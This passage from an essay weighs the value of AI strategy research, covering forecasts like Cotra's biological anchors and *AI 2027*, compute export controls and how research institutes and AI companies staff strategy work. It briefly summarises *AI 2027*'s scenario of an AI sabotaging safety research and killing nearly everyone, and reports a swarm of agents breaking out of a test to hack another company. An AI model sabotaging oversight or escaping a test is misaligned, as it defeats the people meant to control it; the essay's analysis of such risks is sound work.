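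One of Flynn's readers, who had experience of the medical establishment, objected that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people understand such complex organisations by working in them. The reader wrote that ten clever effective altruists theorising about medicine from outside would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. The reader suggested joining the relevant institutions and working on less important issues there in the meantime.

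Flynn also wanted people to take jobs in government, but mainly so that they would be ready to act once strategists had worked out what to do. His critic thought the strategic knowledge would come from the people in those jobs.

Convergence argued that research should come before involvement in policy. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that dealing with policymakers quickly shows how receptive they are, but warned that approaching the wrong ones, or approaching them badly, could make governments take existential risk less seriously. They thought strategy research was less likely to do direct harm, because it gives general advice and leaves time to correct errors before anyone acts. Daniel replied that people can learn how a government works without recommending anything to it, by interviewing officials or taking a job there. Rozendal agreed, and said the paper should have warned against trying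 to change things without enough understanding, since simply being part of a system and observing it didn't seem very risky. Given this concession, working in a ministry for a year looks like a serious alternative to spending that time writing strategy papers.

Another of Flynn's readers, who claimed an inside view of Washington, thought waiting was dangerous. If people worried about advanced AI made no proposals, others who cared less about safety would write the rules and gain influence by doing so. Early mistakes could be useful if they were reversible, since people would learn from them before the stakes rose. The reader also predicted that policymakers would not neglect AI for long, and that holding back would lead to worse policy rather than none. Governments have since become far more active on AI, as predicted. Convergence also accepted part of this argument, allowing that people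 may have to act on poor information when others are about to do something hard to reverse.

### What if influence is the shortage?

Rozendal and colleagues also raised an objection to their own conclusion, that there might already be enough strategic knowledge to act on but only a few people willing and able to use it. In that case, they wrote, resources would do more good if spent on lobbying or on gaining influence for people who would make good decisions. They found it hard to judge how likely this was. They noted that influence and coalitions may take decades to build, which is a reason to start early, but that some strategy research also takes a long time.

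At least one important funder wanted more strategic knowledge. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance to spend money as fast as it wanted, partly because it lacked strategic clarity. His team didn't know which "intermediate goals" were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. These are goals more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a particular project. If his team had known which ones to support, it could have funded anyone who pursued them effectively, whatever their motives.

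A stalled decision like this is unusually good evidence of a shortage. But the evidence comes from one funder, and Muehlhauser named other obstacles. Few people shared Open Philanthropy's concern for the far future (he guessed a few thousand worldwide), and fewer still had the skills to work on AI governance. It was also hard to define research projects that people without that concern could do usefully.

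### Has the uncertainty lasted?

After hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus among them. They disagreed about whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, how AI is most likely to cause one, and whether anyone could reliably align a system built with familiar methods once it surpassed people in most areas. He wrote that there might even have been less agreement in 2021 than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more views. He found clarity easier to reach in biosecurity.

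Seven years after Bostrom's book, the uncertainty remained. This supports the premise that people don't know what to do, but weakens the premise that research can tell them. Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, including himself, had tried to provide strategic clarity, but that the field didn't obviously have much more of it than before. The work had to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to guide action, and he thought it very hard to achieve all three at once.

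Muehlhauser credited some research since 2015 with small gains, including work on when advanced AI might arrive, CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Apart from Hanson's book, most of these relied on the kind of detailed facts and figures that Daniel favoured. Muehlhauser advised most people who wanted to do strategic research to first study widely, talk to veterans, and work in a government or a leading AI company. They could also take on a narrow question from someone who already had that experience. His advice fits the view that strategists need inside knowledge better than Flynn's view that they need a rare talent for untangling concepts.

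Open Philanthropy also commissioned research on the disagreement. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 (47%) replied. They gave their views on funding for each of 53 intermediate goals and could suggest others. The survey also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the development of advanced AI with good long-term results. Other questions covered the size of the risk and when transformative AI would arrive.

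The public description of the survey explains its design but gives no figures for how much people disagreed. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, with a policy on how readers may share them. People first had to request access, but later anyone with the link could read the results. This is better than the secrecy Wei Dai complained about in 2013, but it still makes the results awkward to use in public debate. The survey does show publicly that a large funder still thought the question worth paying to answer in late 2022.

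People agree much more about what AI companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and 51 responded. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed, according to GovAI's *New Survey*.

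These results count against the claim that people know almost nothing about what would help. However, the experts rated each practice separately, so someone could approve of all 50 without knowing which mattered most. Experts could also agree that companies should allow audits but disagree about whether to achieve this through persuasion, law or public pressure. That is a strategic choice, similar to the one between the two programmes in the earlier worked example.

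Organisations have continued to follow very different plans since these surveys. MIRI now seeks a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, while Coefficient Giving is spending far more on technical safety than before. Both could be sensible parts of a larger plan, but the people behind them evidently disagree about how likely technical work is to succeed.

Not everyone concludes from such disagreement that the field needs more strategic thinking. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in AI safety about their overall views of the problem. A handful objected to the project's aim because they thought people in the field already spent too much time on theories of impact, meaning explanations of how their work will eventually do good. The interviews were informal and the sample wasn't representative, so they can't show how common this opinion is. The opinion may also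 be compatible with a shortage of strategic research, since many people could each spend a few hours a month worrying about strategy while nobody in the field had the time and inside knowledge to study one question properly.

### A better investment than what?

Bostrom, Flynn and Convergence mostly compared strategic research with acting too soon. Whether to move money from technical to strategic research is a different question, and uncertainty about policy isn't enough to answer it.

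Flynn thought governments could safely follow only three or four recommendations in 2017, and the first he listed was to fund safety research. The others were to commit to the common good, to avoid arms races and, more tentatively, to fund joint international research projects. Muehlhauser counted particular lines of technical alignment research among the few goals that Open Philanthropy considered clearly worth pursuing. He had met sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in technical alignment grants, though he said those had some too. Both men therefore saw technical research as one of the safer choices for someone unsure what else to do.

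Convergence's rule doesn't help with the choice between strategic and technical research, because its ladder has no level for technical research. A strategist can use the rule to decide whether to move to tactics, but an interpretability researcher can't use it to decide whether to become a strategist.

Uncertainty could still favour strategy over technical work if technical work might also be doing harm, as Dai feared of Friendly AI research, or if a strategic finding would redirect many technical researchers to something more useful. The most relevant question on which Muehlhauser found no consensus is whether anyone could reliably align very capable systems built with familiar methods. If no one could, much current technical work may be misdirected, and showing this convincingly would be far more useful than another experiment. But technical researchers may be best placed to show it, because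 doing so would require testing the methods and finding out where they fail.

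## What has strategic research produced, and has it changed decisions?

The Future of Humanity Institute and others had already spent years on strategic research when Max Daniel commented on Convergence Analysis's paper in 2019. Daniel wrote that if the next project was as valuable as Convergence believed, he would expect to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years. David Kristoffersson of Convergence hoped to produce some soon, but warned that foundational research may take time to produce useful results.

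Seven years later, strategic research has produced several well-known results. Their value is hard to measure, so it is easier to ask whether they changed anyone's decisions. The best evidence would be an official or company document that cites the research as a reason for a decision. A participant's recollection is weaker evidence, and a large readership shows only that people noticed the research.

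### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her method. She started from the amount of computation a human brain does, estimated how much it would take to train a neural network of that size, and allowed for algorithms becoming more efficient. Nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, so she took a weighted average of several. The largest was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations, compared with about 10²³ to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time. She then estimated when someone could afford enough computation.

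Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late to most people in this debate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces the error mainly to one input. The model's key quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023. The table compares the yearly growth that he and Cotra assumed with Epoch AI's later figures. The last row, calculated from these rates, shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold, roughly the increase the forecast had to cover.

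| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computation | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Years to grow a trillionfold | 22 | 12 |

Correcting the efficiency figure alone would cut the 22 years to 13. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a task that researchers couldn't optimise directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image-recognition task was easy.

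The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", one of MIRI's strategic outputs of 2013. It was meant for forecasters like Cotra, but she used a summary from her colleague Paul Christiano instead of examining the study in detail, because it mostly predated modern machine learning.

A wrong forecast can still be useful if other people can find the faulty part and replace it. Cotra published her inputs and her doubts about them, so readers could argue about each one. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, which gave a date of 2030. A sceptic could object that if Cotra had started with the right efficiency figure, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date sounding reasonable.

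The evidence that Cotra's report changed a decision is mostly testimony. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, relied on it in 2021 when he argued publicly that AI could make this the most important century in history. But Open Philanthropy had been trying to spend more on AI since about 2015, so the report can't have been its original reason for doing so. It may have had more influence on the pace of spending, where its error could have made funders spend much too slowly. A funder who thought AI safety was hard, believed Cotra's original date and followed Cook and Corlouer's spending model would have spent at about a seventh of the rate that now looks right. Cotra had brought her estimate forward to 2040 by 2022, which would have limited the underspending.

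### Governing AI through computing power

The strongest case for strategic research concerns what a government could control if it wanted to control AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but the chips that train the largest models are physical objects, companies need thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

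Researchers at the think tank CSET recorded which countries' firms dominated each stage of this supply chain. In January 2021 one of them, Saif Khan, recommended that the US and its allies restrict exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of both that equipment and the most advanced AI chips to China. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had moved to the White House in 2021, and Khan also worked at the National Security Council under President Biden. People who knew the research were close to the decision, but this is only circumstantial evidence that the research influenced it. The government cited Chinese weapons and surveillance as its reasons and didn't mention the danger of losing control of AI.

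The controls might also have come without CSET. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which counts the date among his mistakes. If the controls would otherwise have come when he predicted, the research brought them forward by at most two years.

Rules on the largest models provide better evidence. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's preamble gives as a reason that the amount of computation used in training is one relevant way to approximate a model's capabilities, which is the central claim of this line of research. The preamble doesn't say who persuaded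 the legislators of this.

Strategic research can change a decision without improving it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. The EU's threshold will also catch less over time unless officials lower it, because training is becoming more efficient. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with a tenth of the computation in about two years. The export controls may have slowed China, the main rival of the US, but they may also have encouraged it to build its own chip industry and reinforced both governments' belief that they were in a contest.

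Khan is still working on these questions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to AI company employees who want governments to "pace" the most advanced AI development. It recommends developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other, and extending the US lead over China to buy time for managing risks. Both depend on knowing where the chips are, so the same research can help governments cooperate or compete.

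### Surveys of AI researchers

Good data doesn't always lead to a decision. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences several times about when AI will surpass people and how bad the outcome could be. In its 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

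The same survey also showed how much the answers depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it's hard to see how both dates could be right. Knowing how unstable experts' forecasts are helps anyone tempted to plan around them.

People often quote the surveys, but that is weak evidence of influence, and some of the quotations have misled readers. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI. That figure came from a question AI Impacts had put to only some of its respondents. A more general and less leading question about the same outcome, put to a larger group, had a median answer of 5%. Both figures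 are alarming, but millions of people may have learned the 10% one.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has probably had more readers than any other piece of strategic research since *Superintelligence*. It describes month by month how AI could surpass people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding, then AI research. China steals its best model. Staff then find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds an AI that does what people want.

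Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the project in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people said that AI might take over, but he thought nobody had worked out in detail how it would happen. The project took more than a year and, by a rough count from his account, about three person-years of work from its three main writers. Some numerical forecasts, such as those for computing power, were finished early and used directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone, and how fast it would improve after that, came later. By then, moving the events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the text, so these forecasts served mostly to explain the writers' reasoning. Readers who assumed that a model had generated the dates overestimated the forecasts' role.

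The team tried for some time to write a good ending to the story that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. A longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions that they found hard to believe. Someone writing a general essay in favour of slowing down might never have noticed this difficulty. The team later addressed it in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a verified agreement between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

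Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview about *AI 2040*, write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked about a pause in AI development, he worried that China might not pause too. People in the field have argued about whether this counts as success. *AI 2027* was meant to show the danger of racing, but Vance responded with a concern about the race with China. Still, he didn't dismiss a pause outright, which was unusual in a government that approached most new technologies by asking how to beat China.

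Kokotajlo, who led the project, also told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he put the chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). His testimony doesn't show that the work changed policy. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) found almost no substantive response from the government that month.

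Some politicians were taking AI risk more seriously by then, but events explain this at least as well as *AI 2027* does. The Los Angeles Times linked the growing calls for action to a warning from a former Anthropic researcher and described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked another company. People who had read a detailed scenario may have understood these events faster, but finding out would require interviewing the politicians.

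The best evidence that *AI 2027* changed anything is its effect on individuals. Lifland said that it had brought people into AI safety, and thought they probably understood the danger more clearly than if they had arrived another way. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one reader reported that the scenario was the first thing to make the danger feel urgent. But Lifland was disappointed by how little good research had followed. A few people wrote alternative scenarios, which he found less exciting than he had hoped, and some critics found real faults in the team's forecasting model.

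### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their own predictions, which few strategists do. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they thought most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
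|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%. The result for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Progress was slightly ahead of their model's prediction, but at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph they had published with an error in it.

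By August 2026 the team thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with a central estimate of about 75% (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Part of the change from its earlier assessment may come from the method, because the team had dropped some older predictions from the comparison. The scenario's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. It had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the team saw no sign of this.

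Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", described each year up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found that 19 of his 35 predictions for 2022–2024 were completely correct, which is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT existed. His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024.

None of this tests the most important part of *AI 2027*. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* pointed out that the team can check its predictions about revenue and test scores, but not its claims about whether an AI shares human goals, until something goes badly wrong. Even Lifland gives less than a 50% chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone, as it does in the ending the team thought more likely. Accurate revenue predictions should make us more confident that the team understands the industry,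 but they are weak evidence about extinction.

Test scores don't show when human-level AI will arrive either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is far away, if they believe the tests are a poor measure of progress towards it.

Accuracy and usefulness can also conflict. If a warning persuades governments to slow AI down, the events it described won't happen when predicted. The AI Futures Project now says its forecasts assume AI will advance as fast as is technically possible. That assumption makes the forecasts more useful for comparing policies but harder to prove wrong, because the team could attribute a delay to regulation.

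A vivid story reaches far more people than a table of probabilities, and they mostly remember its details. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that its writers expected superhuman AI in that year. The writers considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but their median dates were later. Journalists also attributed Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo, although the website labelled them correctly. In a comment on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, another researcher praised the team for being open about the limits of its approach, but noted that many people misread or oversimplify it anyway.

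### Ideas that fed competition

Strategic research can do worse than confuse people. Reasoning about AI risk helped to create OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies. In early 2015 Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog. That May, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. The email is a participant's own explanation, written at the time, so it is better evidence than there is for most claims that strategic ideas did good. The episode predates Daniel's challenge, but a fair account of the field's influence has to include it.

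The clearest candidate for similar harm since 2019 is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that the US had to stay ahead of China, and that the US government would end up running a national project to build superintelligence. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

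*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would become less important. This error weakens his advice more than his forecast, because a national lead is harder to protect when strong models are free to download.

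US officials had treated China as a technological rival for years before most of them had heard of AGI, so safety researchers didn't invent the race. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June that its members were probably numb to the headlines, reports and memos about "America's AI race with China". One more essay therefore probably did little to change how officials saw China. It may have had more effect by convincing them that superintelligence was close enough to be worth racing for.

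The same problem affects warnings about danger. A strategist who explains why advanced AI could be catastrophic has to explain how powerful it could be, and some readers will be more interested in the power. Researchers can reduce this risk by showing drafts to people likely to misread them, or by sharing a sensitive finding only with those who need it. Both precautions make it harder for others to check and build on the work, which was Wei Dai's complaint about MIRI.

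### Would technical research pass the same test?

Some technical results have had a much clearer influence. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI from people's judgements. People compared pairs of short video clips of the AI's behaviour, and a second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. The AI then learned to do what that model rated highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and said when it released ChatGPT that it had trained the chatbot this way.

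A company's own description of its product is very good evidence that it adopted the method. It is much less certain that the method made the world safer. It made language models more helpful and less offensive, which also made them easier to sell, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race. Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that it had sped up AI only modestly and that better safety methods depended on it. Others in the field disagreed. As with export controls, the decision is easy to trace, but its effect on risk is a matter of judgement.

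Technical research also produces disappointments. Several laboratories invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a way of breaking down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it had given them lower priority as a result. Strategic research has few equivalents, because it rarely produces a result that everyone agrees is negative.

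Christiano's group and the DeepMind team had an advantage over most strategists because they worked for the companies that would use their findings. CSET had to persuade a government, and the AI Futures Project wanted to persuade several governments. Technical researchers can also test whether their method works before asking anyone to adopt it. These advantages help explain why technical results lead to more decisions that outsiders can trace. But many of those decisions are small, while a single change in national policy may affect every company at once.

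Some technical work has mattered mainly through strategic research. The image-recognition study that misled Cotra was accurate about its own subject, and the mistake was applying it to something else. The AI Futures Project based its earlier model on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. By August 2026 the team relied mostly on estimates of how much AI speeds programmers up, because nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace them. Kokotajlo takes the lower bound of his estimate from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR's researchers thought those figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. These results changed a forecast, but whether they did any good depends on whether someone acts on it.

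### Was Daniel right?

Daniel had more hope for gathering facts than for reasoning from first principles, and the record mostly supports him. The strategic research that most plausibly changed policy was on computing power, and it depended on detailed knowledge of the chip industry. Epoch AI has since collected much of the data on AI research that Daniel asked for in 2019, and that data allowed Crox to repair Cotra's forecast. Cotra's reasoning has held up well, but her model failed where she had gathered the fewest facts.

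His distinction is less clear than it looks, though. Studying ASML's customers only made sense once someone had noticed that chips would be easier to control than data or algorithms. That fairly simple idea became useful because people then spent years on the details. Cotra's framework played a similar role in forecasting by showing later researchers which quantities to measure.

The AI Impacts surveys show that gathering data does not guarantee influence either. Many people were curious about the results, but few decisions depended on whether the median expert said 2047 or 2060. By contrast, officials used CSET's facts to decide which exports to restrict.

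William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025) is the best recent example of the kind of work Daniel doubted. They ask what would follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Besides AI takeover, they consider new weapons, seizures of power by small groups, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Their most practical claim is that people can't leave all these problems for a future superintelligence to solve, because some decisions will come before it exists and be hard to reverse. A government that writes rules for space resources before companies can exploit them may be following their advice.

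It's too early to say whether anyone will. The paper is mostly argument, its subjects are years away from most officials' concerns, and so far it has influenced other researchers' work much more visibly than decisions. But Daniel's test would also have been unfair to *Superintelligence* 18 months after publication. Work of this kind may take a decade to show results, and Forethought's own forecasts imply that there may be less time than that.

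Convergence produced none of these works, so it has not itself proved Daniel wrong. Others have answered part of his challenge, because defenders of strategic research can now name a specific idea that governments wrote into their rules, though it came from people who knew a great deal about semiconductors.

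## How do institutes, AI companies and funders decide how much strategy to do?

To divide its effort well, an organisation would ask whether its next recruit would do more good as a strategist or as a technical researcher. Few organisations have published an answer. Their choices also depend on whom they can hire, who judges their results, who funds them, and whether anyone will act on their findings.

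### Why technical work is often the easier choice

Most organisations do what their staff already know how to do, and staff are best at recognising talent in their own field. A laboratory full of machine-learning engineers can easily hire another engineer but will struggle to tell a good strategist from someone who only sounds like one. Even the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which wanted generalists, had trouble finding them. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that many applicants seemed too narrow and not interested enough in connecting their research to other people's. In 2018 FHI started a two-year programme for young researchers to learn its way of working.

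Technical results are also easier to judge, because a new training method can be tested against the old one. Rozendal and colleagues, who wanted more strategy research, conceded that its value is hard to assess even after a project has finished, because its consequences are hard to trace. A manager who has to justify a budget every year will find experiments easier to defend.

Universities add to this pressure by rewarding publications. Rozendal and colleagues believed that most researchers on existential risk had strategic models that would fall short of academic standards if they wrote them down. They advised research organisations to encourage staff to publish such ideas anyway, outside journals. The advice is sensible for the field, but a young researcher who follows it may gain readers and still not get a permanent job.

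Strategy researchers outside AI companies can't see how capable a company's unreleased models are, or how much those models speed up the company's own research, so they have to guess. Strategists may also have good reasons not to publish, because, as Rozendal and colleagues pointed out, people with conflicting goals can frustrate a plan once they learn of it. Research that only a few people are allowed to read earns its writer little public credit, and funders can't easily compare it with other work.

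### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI had a stated rule for choosing topics. According to Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, it tried to work where its marginal benefit was greatest and leave other worthy subjects to other people or the future. From 2016, FHI said on its website that it looked for questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some known way of making progress. It also thought a few actions matter far more than the rest, which makes it worth spending up to half the difference in value between the best and second-best actions on working out which is best.

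In its early years FHI couldn't afford to follow the rule. It had three salaried researchers besides Nick Bostrom, and they felt obliged to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise. Their first major project was part of an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The institute produced 40 journal papers in under two years, but Sandberg quotes a complaint from the time that a lack of unrestricted money forced it to chase academic grants and do less relevant work. As late as 2013 to 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers' shared catastrophe models put the whole industry at risk, work that Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit.

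Around 2010 FHI moved away from human enhancement because it had decided that AI and global catastrophes would probably matter much more in the coming years. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its members later began to publish at AI conferences, partly because AI researchers doubted there was any real science in the subject. FHI did mainly strategic work, but its technical work made the AI researchers it wanted to influence more willing to listen to it.

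FHI then came to think a technical solution might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use it. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which became the institute's largest team. By then FHI had plenty of money. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

Much of that grant remained unspent. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, had little capacity to process new appointments, and from 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds. Lead researchers left, and so did most of a promising group of junior researchers. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions, and reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small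 grant paid into the institute's account. He also admits that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. This is an insider's account, and the faculty might describe the events differently.

FHI had money, able people and an audience that included the British government and the United Nations, but at the end it did not have permission to hire. A funder would therefore have been wrong to infer from its shrinking staff that strategists were scarce or that interest in strategy was falling.

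### GovAI and Forethought

In 2021, FHI's governance team became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), to escape what Sandberg describes as the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. By McAleese's count, GovAI had about 40 full-time equivalents in 2025, as many people as FHI had at its peak.

GovAI describes its purpose as helping decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI, by doing research and training people. This favours questions that a government or company is already asking, such as which safety practices AI developers should adopt. In a remark quoted by Rozendal and colleagues, Dafoe said while he was GovAI's director that researchers were too uncertain about the core problems to choose topics by working out which was most neglected and useful. He advised newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape instead.

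Forethought, with about eight people, takes nearly the opposite approach and deliberately includes questions in its research that no official has to answer yet. It doesn't need a philosophy department's approval to hire anyone, and it publishes most of its work on its own website.

The difference in size between GovAI and Forethought probably owes more to demand than to judgements about whose work is more valuable. A ministry drafting an AI law needs people who have studied company practices and will hire GovAI's former fellows, but it has no post for a specialist in the rights of digital minds. Donors can also see GovAI's alumni in influential jobs, whereas to assess Forethought they would have to read its papers and decide whether they were right.

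### Strategy teams at AI companies

OpenAI's teams have the most public history because several people explained why they left. Its Superalignment team, announced in July 2023, did technical research on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to launching products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, so doing technical work evidently did not protect the team when it competed with products for the same chips.

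A smaller group, AGI Readiness, came closer to strategic research. Miles Brundage led it, and it advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the group's members to other teams. He wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and be more impartial than he could as an employee. He also wrote that no leading company was ready for AGI.

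OpenAI had also created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke it up in early 2026, moved its seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, connects this with the end of Superalignment and describes OpenAI as spreading its safety and mission work across research and product groups. But the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is different from researching how to do that. As chief futurist, Achiam could conceivably do more strategic research than the team did, if he has time to think.

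OpenAI's Preparedness team has lasted longer. It began in 2023 and tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI moved the team's first head to other research in 2024 and advertised for a new one in late 2025. The team has most likely survived because its results feed into decisions about releasing models, so the company needs someone to produce them.

Other companies have created strategy posts. Google DeepMind recruited Dafoe from GovAI to lead its work on long-term strategy and governance, and its co-founder Shane Legg leads a council on AGI safety. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the teams that test for dangerous capabilities, study social effects and do economic research into the Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic argued that the institute could draw on information that only the makers of AI systems have.

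OpenAI's usual explanation, that it is spreading safety work across the company, makes more sense for technical research than for strategy. A method for making models honest is useful only if the people training the models adopt it, so it may help to have its inventors work alongside them. But no product team decides whether the company should build its next model at all, and a strategist assigned to one will probably stop asking that question.

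### Access against independence

Employees of an AI company can learn things that outsiders can't, and can raise concerns with decision-makers before they decide. But the company must approve what they publish, and it has a large financial interest in their conclusions. The employees often have a financial interest too, because they own shares.

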